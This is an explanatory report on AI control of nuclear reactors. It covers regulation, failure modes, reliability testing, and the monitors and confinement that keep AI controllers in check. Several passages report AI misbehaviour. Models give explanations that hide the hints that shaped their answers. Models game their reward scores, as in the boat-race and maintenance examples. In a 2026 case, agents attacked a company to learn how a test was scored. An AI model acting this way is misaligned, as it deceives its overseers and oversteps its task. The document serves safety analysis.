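Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In one experiment, they gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always "A", then asked a new question. The models became more likely to choose "A" even when it was wrong. Their step-by-step explanations defended the choice using the content of the question and almost never mentioned the pattern. Across 13 kinds of task, such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

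Models that write out long reasoning before they answer have the same weakness. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where a model had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. These models are now old and newer ones may do better, but the experiments show that a convincing explanation is not sufficient evidence of what caused a model's answer.

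The problem can also arise when one program makes the diagnosis and a language model describes it, as in Argonne's research tool. If the description is wrong, the operator may reject a correct diagnosis or accept a wrong one for reasons that played no part in the diagnosis. Investigators would therefore need both outputs, and a licensee that kept only the language model's summary would have lost the more important one.

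People also give wrong accounts of their own reasons, often sincerely. Investigators usually check these accounts against other people's testimony, instrument records and simulator experiments. They can check an AI's account in the same way, by testing whether changing a supposed reason changes the decision. They should not take the account itself as proof of why the AI acted.

### What American rules require of people

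American law allows only licensed people to work a reactor's controls, meaning the equipment that directly affects its power or chain reaction. The licensing rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope* (1987), apply to any "individual" who manipulates the controls and to anyone the licensee puts in charge of a licensed operator's work. Software cannot hold a licence. Reactors have long had automatic equipment that moves control rods, so the rules do not plainly forbid a trained model from moving them. But under the older rules that cover today's power plants, a licensed operator must be present at the controls whenever the reactor is running.

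A newer set of rules for commercial reactors, called Part 53, gives automation more room. It is optional and took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote separate staffing rules for two classes of plant. In one class, people must act to limit some accidents, and the NRC licenses them individually. The other class, in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, meets the safety criteria without relying on human action. (eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations.)

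Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*, anyone at a self-reliant plant whose job may involve working the controls automatically holds a general licence, without applying for an individual one, provided they follow its restrictions. The licensee trains and examines these workers using NRC-approved programmes.

Part 53 also lets a reactor change its power automatically in response to outside demand, which the older rules do not permit. There must be a way to block a demand that would threaten safety, but eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026) allows a licensed person, an automated control system or an automatic protection system with extra-cautious limits to do this. A person therefore does not have to approve or reject each change.

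People still have several duties. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026) requires the plant to let licensed operators shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are working. A self-reliant plant must have enough operators to monitor every fuelled reactor continually and to provide "continuity of responsibility" at all times. Every applicant must also describe the responsibilities of staff and automation, and show which safety functions depend on people, automation or passive features.

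The clearest limit on autonomy is that a licensee may depart from its licence conditions in an emergency, when it must do so immediately to protect the public, only if a senior operator or generally licensed operator approves the action first. If an AI found a way to save the core that breached those conditions, it could not lawfully carry it out without that approval. Seeking approval could delay the response, but it keeps an identifiable person responsible for breaking the normal rules.

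These provisions specify who must be on duty but not what that person must know about why the AI takes an action. A control-room operator could satisfy the duty to monitor by watching temperatures and pressures without knowing why the AI was changing them.

### The proposal for microreactors

On 1 May 2026 the NRC proposed a further set of rules, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. According to the NRC's summary, the rules would permit design features and programmes that enable off-site or autonomous operation. To qualify, a developer would have to show that an accident would give someone at the site boundary a radiation dose of no more than 1 rem, roughly what an average American receives from natural background in three years. The reactor could also hold no more than 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel material, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes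 New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*.

The NRC's proposal, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), again separates plants that depend on their operators from plants that do not. At the latter, the licensee would train and examine its own operators and report their names to the NRC once a year. The NRC would approve the examination methods but not the training programme, although it could inspect both. A simulator of the complete control room would be optional.

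The NRC does not expect these operators to have a role in the plant's safety functions, but it would still let them authorise emergency departures from the licence because it cannot predict every situation. It also recognises that very long periods may pass before any of them needs to control the reactor by hand. An operator would therefore have the final say in situations nobody had foreseen, despite having little practice. This is close to what Elish describes, though the radiation limit should keep the consequences of a mistake much smaller than at a large plant.

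Other parts of the proposal could affect investigations into the cause of a failure. Developers could use industry-approved quality programmes instead of the NRC's standard requirements, which include a duty to find the cause of significant faults. They could also propose their own definition of a "basic component", a term that helps determine which suppliers must report defects to the NRC. A sensible definition would include an AI that can affect safety. If a narrow definition excluded it, the supplier might have only contractual duties to the licensee.

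The NRC asked for comments by 15 June 2026 on remote and autonomous operation. The executive order behind the proposal required a final rule by 23 November 2026.

### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites, whereas the United States also licenses individual operators. Standard licence conditions require the licensee to keep operating records, investigate incidents and appoint suitably qualified people to control any work that could affect safety. These duties apply whether a person, a conventional automatic controller or an AI took the action.

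British regulation sets goals, and the licensee must prove in a written safety case that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. It has to convince the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), so saying that it doesn't know why a model made a decision would be a poor answer. However, the licensee might argue successfully that it doesn't need to explain every decision if other equipment makes the model's worst possible decision harmless.

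It is hard for a licensee to know in advance what evidence the ONR would accept. The ONR has been working on this question since at least 2020, when Adelard reviewed the ONR's safety principles to see where AI might disrupt them. In 2023 the ONR helped to fund a trial in which Adelard and others drew up example safety, security and environmental cases for AI systems. The ONR published its own approach in April 2024, and a set of principles with the American and Canadian regulators that September. Adelard's latest work for the ONR still lists areas that need research, so a licensee that applied now would help to set the standard it had to meet.

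The European Union's AI Act (2024), a general law, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include any AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the Act does not ban fully automated operation, but requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, including, where appropriate, built-in limits that the AI cannot override. The people who oversee a system need competence, training and authority. Article 14 adds that they must be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system, and that the design should help them stay aware of automation bias.

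The Act may not cover an AI that runs a reactor. Its original explanatory notes describe safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect people or equipment but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A leak detector fits that description better than the main power controller does. But the Act's own definition also includes components whose failure would endanger people, which suggests that the controller would be covered.

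The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and their users must generally keep the logs for at least six months. That may be enough to investigate a sudden shutdown, but it is far too short for a latent failure, such as a wrong maintenance decision that matters only years later. National nuclear rules can require longer retention. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some AI decisions that significantly affect them, but it exempts critical infrastructure.

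The high-risk duties for AI in critical infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, European licensees have to rely on existing nuclear law.

### Whether existing rules are enough

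In June 2023, the NRC began reviewing whether its regulations and more than 500 guidance documents could handle AI. It reported in October 2024 that the framework is "generally sufficient", though some areas may need clearer guidance.

The review, by the Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit engineering organisation in Texas, found potential gaps in 71 guides, or at most about one in seven, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The largest group covers periodic testing and monitoring and assumes that people do the work. Other guides assume that people operate the equipment, or lack advice on how to judge a calculation made by AI. The institute also found it unclear whether operators should still train on controls that an AI normally operates, and whether the AI needs a switch for handing control back to them.

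Few binding regulations rule out the use of AI, because most require an action to be completed without specifying that a person must do it. The exceptions for calculations are narrow. The rules call for models that follow the physics when engineers analyse emergency core cooling or the toughness of metal. The institute suggested that new guides on issues common to many uses of AI might be more practical than amending all 71 existing guides.

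Technology-neutral rules do not go out of date with each new model, and a licensee cannot escape a safety limit by changing its software. A limit on reactor temperature applies to whatever controls the temperature. The NRC can therefore consistently call its rules sufficient while having none specific to AI, although Fierce Network's opinion article *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* calls this contradictory. But the institute mainly asked whether the rules and guides allow AI and provide a way to evaluate it. A rule can allow an AI to replace a human action without settling who is accountable for that action afterwards. The rules are flexible enough to permit AI, but that flexibility leaves accountability to be settled in each licensee's application and the NRC staff's review of it.

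Those reviewers therefore matter a great deal, and Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms* that governments are weakening them. Their report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, is mainly about efforts to build reactors quickly to power data centres. They object to regulators losing independence and to political pressure to relax radiation standards. They also see a conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the nuclear firms that will supply them with electricity.

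Guerra and Khlaaf's criticism of AI-written licence applications bears directly on accountability. They argue that engineers learn why a plant is safe, and weigh one design against another, by writing the application. If a language model writes the argument, the company may submit a good document that nobody there could defend under questioning. This is a strong point, but they go too far when they call a faster and cheaper process using AI impossible. A model could format tables or find old test reports while engineers did the reasoning. Their warning that the smallest licensing mistake could be catastrophic is true of some mistakes, but reviewers and independent layers of protection exist because people make mistakes in applications too.

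Later events support some of their concerns. The final version of Part 53 omits the principle that licensees should keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC replied that its general radiation rules cover the matter.

The NRC has also been losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks". The White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC's new rule lets developers reuse test data from government reactor projects. Critics feared that it would bypass independent oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and had added wording to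 confirm that safety standards would not change.

The NRC's assurance covers its legal duties, but Crowell is concerned about whether enough experienced people remain to carry them out. New reviewers of conventional equipment can at least draw on decades of precedent. If an AI controlled part of a reactor, they would have to judge whether the supervisor could use the veto in practice, whether the records would let an investigator reproduce the AI's decisions, and who would be accountable if the cause of a failure were never found.

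## Unforeseen failures

Safety-assurance engineers, who assemble and check the evidence that a plant is safe, worry about failures that nobody has thought of and that reviewers therefore cannot ask about. They argue that nuclear safety depends on listing what can go wrong, and that nobody can draw up a complete list for a trained model. An unlisted failure can occur without an attacker or a careless operator, even when every part of the system is working as its makers intended.

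### Why the list is hard to write

Analysts assess conventional equipment using failure modes and effects analysis. They list the ways each component could fail. A valve, for example, can stick open, stick shut, leak or move too slowly. They then trace how each failure would affect the rest of the plant and estimate from maintenance records how often it happens. The method works because a valve has one function and few ways to fail.

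The method is much harder to apply to a trained model, which, as Adelard points out, usually lacks a complete specification. Suppose developers train a model to control the flow of water to a steam generator. They can specify that the water level should stay within 10 centimetres of its target, but that doesn't determine what the model should do when two level sensors disagree, or when a pump slows down without stopping. The training examples determine the response in some of these cases, but no one can tell what it is by inspecting the finished model. An analyst then has to list departures from correct behaviour that nobody has defined.

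The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators' *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) points out that engineering standards favour the simplest suitable technology, because it has the fewest unknown ways to fail. Reactor operators can memorise a logic circuit and readily notice when it malfunctions, but they can't do this with a neural network.

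The same paper distinguishes automation, which follows rules written in advance, from autonomy, which responds to situations nobody anticipated. This ability is the main attraction of autonomy, but it also means the list can't be complete.

People have no complete specification either, yet regulators license them. But the three regulators observe that decades of experience have established what human operators can do and where they are weak. There is no such record for AI. Operators also differ from one another, so one may catch another's mistake, whereas two copies of a model usually make the same mistake on the same input. The licensing of people is still a reason not to require a complete list of possible failures before allowing any AI. A fairer test is whether a model's unknown failures would be rarer or milder than those of the people or equipment it replaces.

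Some uses could pass that test. Workers handle radioactive material in glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves built into the wall. An AI doing this work might damage a cabinet in an unforeseen way, but the regulators suggest that this risk could be negligible compared with the radiation dose workers would avoid.

### Conditions the training data did not cover

A trained model is most reliable in conditions like those in its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the ones in which the model is used, and it occurs routinely in a reactor. The fuel changes as it burns, so the same movement of a control rod has a different effect late in an operating cycle than at the start. Deposits build up inside the steam generators, and a replacement pump vibrates differently from the old one. A model trained on the first six months of a cycle could make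 slightly wrong adjustments in the next six, even if nothing in the plant had broken.

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend automatic monitoring for data drift and model drift. In data drift, the incoming readings no longer resemble the training data, for example because a hot summer has made the cooling water warmer than ever before. A simple program can detect this by comparing each reading with the range in the training data. In model drift, the plant no longer behaves as the model learned. For example, if deposits narrow a pipe, the same valve position lets less water through, though each reading may still look normal. Engineers can detect this only by comparing the model's predictions with what the plant did, and by then the model has already acted on those predictions.

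Licensees can also cause a shift by using a model for a new task. The regulators' paper describes a camera system trained to spot fires in an auxiliary building. Reusing it in a room full of safety equipment would be cheap, but it might miss a fire there because the room looks different. Similarly, a weld-inspection model trained on one type of metal could miss cracks in another.

A serious accident would differ most from the conditions a model was trained on, and the model's training data on such accidents would come mostly from simulations. The model might therefore be least reliable during an accident, when it is most needed.

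### Goals met in the wrong way

Developers often train a model to maximise a score, and the model may find a way of scoring well that they did not intend. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a model that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game, which awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The model learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average, without finishing the race.

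The three regulators give an example in which the AI does not operate the reactor. It analyses maintenance data from the turbine plant and identifies tasks that the licensee could drop. With less maintenance, unnecessary turbine stops become more frequent, and some of them shut the reactor down. If the AI's goal was to reduce maintenance, it has succeeded, but the protection system has to act more often.

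That matters because even a very reliable protection system has some probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that it fails when called upon to act. The frequency of unprotected events is:

unprotected events per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

If the protection system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each demand, a plant with one demand a year can expect an unprotected event once in 10,000 years. With four demands a year, it can expect one every 2,500 years, even though the protection system is just as reliable. The developers could add reactor shutdowns to the score, but only after someone had noticed the connection.

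In 2026, some AI agents went far beyond their assigned tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated one case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). During a cybersecurity test in July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. A narrow controller that outputs one valve position couldn't do this, because it can't write programs or send messages, though it could still exploit a badly chosen score within its small range of actions. The incident is more relevant to proposals that would let a general-purpose agent plan and act across a plant's systems.

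### Confident false output

A diagnosis model usually chooses from a fixed set of faults. It gives each fault a score and then commonly converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent:

share for one fault = e^(score of that fault) ÷ sum of e^(score) for all the faults

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Suppose a model has learned to recognise three faults, a leaking steam generator tube, a stuck valve and a failing pump, and scores them 6, 2 and 1. The formula gives the tube leak 98 per cent, but only because a leak fits the readings much better than the other two faults do. If the real cause is a blocked sensor line, which was not in the training data, the three shares still add up to 100 per cent. The screen may then show a leak as almost certain when there is none, and the crew may shut off a healthy steam generator and lose part of the plant's cooling.

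Developers can add a "none of these" category, but the model then needs examples of faults that nobody has thought of. It helps more to check separately whether the readings resemble anything in the training data, as the false-signal detector at PUR-1 did. The regulators also suggest that AI may need to display its uncertainty and sound an alarm when its performance is questionable. The alarm is probably better, since the experiments on over-reliance found that displaying an AI's confidence did not help people judge when to be careful.

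### Updates

Licensees will have to retrain models as their plants change. An engineer who edits one rule in conventional software can often show which functions depend on it, but the effects of retraining a neural network are harder to isolate because many of the same internal numbers contribute to every answer.

A model might raise false alarms about a pump on cold mornings. Developers add examples from cold mornings and retrain it, and the false alarms stop. But retraining may also unintentionally make the model slower to recognise a real leak, even in summer. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that retraining can introduce new biases or make a model fit its training examples too closely to cope with new ones. They favour dividing an AI into small modules with one function each, so engineers can trace an error and keep it from spreading.

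If fifty small reactors use the same model, an accidental flaw in an update can reach all fifty as easily as malicious code could. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one fault causes several supposedly independent systems to fail at once. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A licensee could test each update on one reactor for a month before installing it on the others. This would expose a flaw that appears every day, but probably not one that appears only during a rare fault.

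### Browns Ferry and Hatch

Components that work properly on their own can also fail because of how they interact, even without AI. At least two American reactors have shut down because their conventional digital equipment had connections whose effects the staff had not foreseen.

Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama is a boiling water reactor with two pumps that drive water through the core. On 19 August 2006, both pumps stopped. The reactor's power was then too high for the reduced water flow, which can make the core unstable. The operators shut the reactor down by hand, as their procedures required. NRC's *Information Notice 2007-15* (2007) explains that the electronic controllers for the pumps had stopped responding. A controller for the water-purification system had failed at the same time, even though it had a built-in duplicate.

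All these controllers shared a data network. Each device on such a network has to read every broadcast message, including those meant for other machines, and too many can make it respond slowly or lock up. Tests at the plant confirmed that heavy traffic made the pump controllers fail, and that the existing network could carry enough traffic to cause the failure. The licensee never established where the messages came from. The purification controller might have sent them, but information from its supplier suggested that heavy traffic had disabled that controller too.

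NRC (2007) later told members of Congress that the operators had shut the reactor down from 40 per cent power and that all the safety systems had worked as designed. It ruled out a cyberattack because the control network had no connection to networks outside the plant. A flood of messages intended for neither pump could stop both, though an analyst who considered them one at a time might well have called them independent because each had its own controller. The licensee disconnected the pump controllers from the network before restarting the reactor, and later installed firewalls to limit the traffic that reached them.

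The Hatch 2 reactor in Georgia was at full power on 7 March 2008 when it lost its normal water supply. NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) records that the falling water level triggered an automatic shutdown. The level kept falling to about 60 inches below the gauge's zero mark, which was still roughly 90 inches (2.3 metres) above the top of the fuel. Emergency pumps started automatically and restored the level, though the flow from one system oscillated until the operators took manual control.

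The licensee notified the NRC that afternoon, before it knew why the water supply had failed. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) traced the event to a software update that an engineer had installed on an office computer used to monitor chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's control systems. The engineer did not know that the update synchronized data between the two systems. When the office computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system, and the reactor was out of service for 48 hours.

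Krebs reported in the Washington Post that the safety systems mistook missing data for a drop in the water level. The NRC's record shows that the level did drop. Both accounts could be partly right if the control system reacted to the reset by cutting off the water, but neither confirms this. The company told Krebs that its staff had already discovered the two-way link between the networks but had not yet corrected it. The engineer who installed the update did not know about the link.

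These events suggest that conventional technology, like AI, can fail in unexpected ways. But an AI that combines data from many systems would need more connections like these. It would also react to missing or delayed data in ways that nobody had written down.

### What testing can prove

Engineers who can't list every failure can still try to measure how often failures happen. If a system fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To claim with confidence C that the true failure rate is no worse than p, engineers need that chance to be no greater than 1 − C. Solving for n gives the number of trials, all without a failure:

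n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000 and 99 per cent confidence:

n = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 46,050

| Probability of failure on demand | Trials needed for 95 per cent confidence | Trials needed for 99 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

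The international nuclear standard IEC 61226 suggests claiming a failure rate no lower than about 1 in 10,000 for any single system that contains software. Lee and colleagues tested their reactor-control model in 2,000 new runs. Even if it had passed every one, the result would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 435, at 99 per cent confidence.

Simulators can run a large number of trials. If each simulated demand lasts ten minutes, 46,050 of them take about 320 days on one simulator, or just over three days on a hundred. But a test plan that allows for one failure needs about 66,400 trials. If the developers retrain the model after a failure, they have a different model and must restart the count from zero.

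Testing a controller that runs continuously means counting hours of operation instead of separate trials. To show with 99 per cent confidence that its rate of dangerous failure is no more than one in 10,000 hours, it would have to run for about 46,000 hours, or more than five years, without a dangerous failure.

The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the demands the system will meet in service, and testers can only sample conditions they know about. Suppose that one real demand in 1,000 arises in conditions that nobody simulated, and that the model fails in half of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least:

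0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

This failure rate is five times the target of 1 in 10,000, even if the model never fails in familiar conditions. Another million trials in those conditions would not improve the figure or reveal the problem. The testers would need to know how often the unfamiliar conditions arise, which they can't measure if they don't know what the conditions are.

Testing every possible input is impractical. Nine signals with 100 distinguishable levels each have 10^18 combinations, which would take more than 30,000 years to test at a million per second. Many of these combinations are physically impossible, but a broken sensor can still produce them as readings. The three regulators conclude that testing alone cannot provide any significant assurance that an AI system is safe.

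### The missing probability

The regulators also stated in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. The testing formula produces a number, but it holds only for conditions like those in the test. This leaves a gap in probabilistic risk analysis, which needs a failure probability for every component that matters. Analysts can take the figure for a pump from decades of records, but for a trained model they would have to guess, or assume the worst and check whether the plant's other systems could keep it safe.

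The danger of an unforeseen failure depends on whether anyone can check the AI's output in time. If an AI helps engineers design a safety system, they can check its work thoroughly before building anything, although CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that an error they miss could seriously affect safety. If the AI controls or protects the reactor directly, people may not have time to check, so either the AI has to work or more robust equipment has to compensate when it fails.

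Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, warn that AI could bring new and unexpected kinds of failure to existing and new reactors. They note that formal verification, or mathematical proof, has limits and may not suit some nuclear uses of AI. The two AI safety cases they cite are narrow, hard to extend and about hypothetical systems. They propose a global observatory to track how the industry uses AI and anticipate the consequences. In time, such a body could collect failure statistics for AI like those for pumps, but one model's record would be of little use in predicting how its successor might fail.

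*Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) adds that a proof of correctness would be a great advance but wouldn't show whether its assumptions fit the real system. Bloomfield, who co-founded Adelard, mainly worries that engineers will produce coherent safety documents, increasingly with AI, about systems they don't really understand. Drawing on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, Bloomfield argues that people first try to fit an unprecedented event into familiar categories, and that disasters happen when they dismiss what doesn't fit. The operators at Three Mile Island did something similar when they misread the high level in the pressuriser. Bloomfield proposes that each person involved in a safety decision set out their understanding of the system so that others can challenge it. This work is still in progress, and a written statement won't reveal a failure that nobody can imagine.

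In its March 2026 report, Adelard concentrates on uses where the plant can tolerate or make up for uncertainty about the AI's reliability. It also advises analysts to study the whole system, including the people in it, before the AI component.

### Analysing unsafe actions

Starting with the whole system is also the idea behind System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Leveson and Thomas explain in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). Analysts using STPA do not begin with broken parts. They take each command that a controller can give and ask when it would be dangerous, whether or not anything has broken. The method has four steps:

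1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of what controls what, with the commands that go out and the readings that come back.
3. Work out when each command, or its absence, would be unsafe.
4. Look for the reasons why each unsafe action might occur.

For an AI that adjusts the flow of water to a steam generator, the losses to prevent are damage to the fuel and damage to the turbine. The hazardous conditions are a water level too low to carry away the reactor's heat and one so high that water enters the steam pipes. The table shows the third step for one command, "reduce the flow".

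| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The AI does not give it when the plant needs it | The level is rising towards the steam pipes, and the flow stays high |
| The AI gives it when it is dangerous | The level is already falling, and the AI reduces the flow further |
| The AI gives it too early or too late | The AI reduces the flow before the reactor's power comes down, and water boils away faster than it arrives |
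| The AI stops too soon or continues too long | The level returns to its target, but the AI keeps reducing the flow |

In the fourth step, analysts ask why the AI might reduce the flow while the level is falling. A sensor might be reading too high, or an overloaded network might be delivering old readings. Another controller might have slowed the pump without the AI receiving that information. The training data might not have included a leak of this kind. Analysts can therefore allow for the model's hidden weaknesses without identifying each one.

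Each row of the table can also become a rule, such as a minimum flow whenever the reactor is above a certain power. These rules supply part of the specification that the model lacked. Engineers can build them into simple equipment that they know how to test.

STPA does not estimate how likely any of these actions is, so it can't supply the missing probability. At Browns Ferry, it could have led analysts to ask what might disable both pump controllers at once, and so to identify the shared network. But the method depends on an accurate diagram. At Hatch, analysts would have missed the cause if their diagram had left out the link between the office computer and the control system.

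The work of STPA also grows quickly with the AI's authority. Analysts must answer four questions about each command, so ten commands require a manageable forty answers. But an AI that can combine ten commands into five-step plans has 100,000 possible plans, and some may be dangerous even though each step is safe alone. STPA is therefore much better suited to an AI that adjusts one flow than to one that starts up and runs a whole reactor.

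## Whether independent safety systems can contain all four risks

Engineers who can't prove that an AI is reliable can put a conventional protection system behind it, so that a bad decision should end in a shutdown instead of an accident. Nobody then has to show that the AI will always decide well. Sceptics reply that the AI and the protection system may have more in common than the plant's diagrams show, so a single cause could make both fail.

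Bye cites a proposal by R. Winther on whether a plant could use AI safely "even if the AI itself is not safe". Bye thinks this might be possible if the claim to safety rests on conventional systems working in parallel, but asks what criteria would prove that an AI is confined, whether it might have hidden links to the rest of the plant, and whether it could introduce common-cause failures that nobody has thought of.

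American rules already require a reactor's control and protection systems to be separate. Under the NRC's general design criteria, the two may share a component, such as a sensor, only if its failure would leave a protection system that still meets every requirement. Supporters can fairly say that an AI would sit on the control side of a boundary regulators have enforced for decades. However, the criterion deals with the failure of single components, and a wrong design assumption or an intruder can affect many at once.

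### Confinement

Confinement means limiting an AI's inputs, outputs and authority so that its worst possible action is known. Adelard describes several ways to limit the outputs. The AI's design can restrict them to a fixed range, conventional software can cap values that are too high, or, most dependably, a physical stop can prevent a valve from opening too far.

The method helps because a model's outputs can be much simpler than its inputs. Suppose an AI reads nine signals and sets the flow through one pipe, between 40 and 60 kilograms a second. Engineers can't test every combination of readings, but they can check whether the plant is safe at every flow in that range. If it is, they don't need to know how the AI will respond to an unusual set of readings. They also have to limit how fast the flow can change, because constant swings between two safe values could wear out the valve.

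Adelard would require every possible combination of settings to be safe, which becomes impractical when the AI controls many things. Ten valves with 100 positions each, for example, have 10^20 combinations.

Safe limits are also not enough to justify using the AI. Adelard points out that a random number generator could satisfy the same limits. British licensees would have to show that the AI does the job better than conventional equipment.

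An AI that only gives advice is still hard to confine, because it can affect the plant through the operators. Adelard gives the example of an AI that only analyses recorded data. It cannot shut down the reactor, but operators may act on its diagnosis. An AI whose advice led a crew to throttle the emergency pumps, as the operators did at Three Mile Island, would defeat the emergency cooling without being connected to it.

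### How a monitor works

Often no fixed range is safe in all conditions. For instance, the right flow of water to a steam generator depends on the reactor's power output. In such cases the plant needs a monitor, a simpler and separately justified system that checks the AI's outputs and blocks or overrides unsafe ones. The algorithm that checks power targets in the simulated molten-salt reactor is one example.

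Adelard divides monitors into three types, according to whether they check the AI's inputs, its internal state or its outputs. For an AI that controls the water flow, they could work together as follows:

1. An environment monitor checks that the incoming readings are within the range for which the developers designed the AI.
2. A health monitor looks for signs inside the AI that its answer is uncertain.
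3. A behaviour monitor compares the AI's command with limits that engineers have shown to be safe.
4. If all the checks pass, the command goes to the valve. If any check fails, the monitor blocks the command and starts a recovery, which puts the plant into a safe state, hands control to someone or something else, or does both.

The environment monitor can easily check single readings, but it usually needs another trained model to recognise an unfamiliar combination of normal-looking readings, and that model may have the same gaps in its data as the AI. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such detectors. It also warns that an AI's confidence value is not a probability and should not be used in reliability calculations. The behaviour monitor is the most useful of the three for safety because it can work without information about how the AI reached its decision.

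The limits of a behaviour monitor are based on two regions: a safe region, where the plant will come to no harm, and an effective region, where tests have shown that the AI performs well. Adelard wants normal operation to stay inside both. If a disturbance pushes the plant out of its normal range but it stays inside both regions, the AI may be able to recover without help. The monitor should intervene when the plant is about to leave either region.

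A strict monitor intervenes earlier than a loose one. In this invented example, the protection system shuts the reactor down when the water level is 50 centimetres below its target, and a fault lowers the level by half a centimetre a second.

| Level at which the monitor intervenes | Time left before the shutdown | Effect on the AI's work |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm below target | 70 seconds | It often interrupts the AI during disturbances that the AI would have corrected |
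| 30 cm below target | 40 seconds | It interrupts the AI in larger disturbances |
| 45 cm below target | 10 seconds | It hardly ever interrupts the AI, but can do little in a real fault |

A strict monitor reduces performance because it will block some good commands. If the AI gives one command a minute and the monitor wrongly blocks one in 10,000, it will interrupt the AI about once a week. Adelard warns that unnecessary shutdowns could cancel out the benefit of the AI. Each shutdown also carries a safety risk because the plant then has to remove the decay heat.

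Recovery is the weakest part of the scheme. Adelard expects that the monitor will usually hand control to a person, because a conventional system could seldom do the AI's job. But if the supervisor needs 110 seconds to notice, understand and act, as in the earlier example of the closing valve, even the strictest monitor in the table leaves too little time. An ordinary PID controller would have to take over before the supervisor does. It might control the level less smoothly than the AI, but this would hardly matter for a few minutes. There is no simple substitute for an AI that plans the start-up of a whole reactor.

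The licensee also has to decide when the AI may resume control. If the AI resumed as soon as the level returned to normal, it and the back-up controller could keep taking over from each other while the fault remained. It would be safer to leave the AI off until a person has found out why the monitor intervened.

An AI that plans is particularly hard to monitor. Adelard notes that the first steps of a good plan may be so unconventional that they look like a fault. A strict monitor might stop the plan halfway and leave the plant in an unintended condition. One alternative is to test the whole plan on a digital twin before any equipment moves. This works best when there is plenty of time, as in design, where an AI that proposes many bad solutions can still be useful if engineers can recognise the good one.

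### When one cause defeats both layers

The strength of the containment argument comes from multiplication. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an AI takes a hazardous action 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and that the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. If the two are independent:

0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 unprotected events a year

An AI that does something dangerous once a decade would then cause one unprotected event in 100,000 years. Even that event would not necessarily release radioactive material, because the physical barriers around the fuel would remain.

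Now suppose that in 1 per cent of cases, whatever caused the AI's hazardous action also disables the protection system. The calculation becomes:

unprotected events per year = hazardous actions per year × [shared fraction + (1 − shared fraction) × probability of failure on demand]

0.1 × [0.01 + (0.99 × 0.0001)] ≈ 0.001

The expected rate of unprotected events is now about one in 1,000 years, a hundred times the earlier rate. The table shows the result for other shared fractions.

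| Share of hazardous actions whose cause also disables the protection system | Unprotected events per year | Average time between events |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.00002 | 50,000 years |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.00011 | about 9,000 years |
| 1 per cent | 0.00101 | about 1,000 years |
| 10 per cent | 0.01 | 100 years |

Once the shared fraction reaches 1 per cent, improving the protection system barely helps. Even if that system failed only once in 100,000 demands, the total would fall by less than 1 per cent. Halving the number of hazardous actions would halve the total, and halving the shared fraction would nearly halve it. A licensee in this position should therefore spend its money on separating the layers or restricting the AI.

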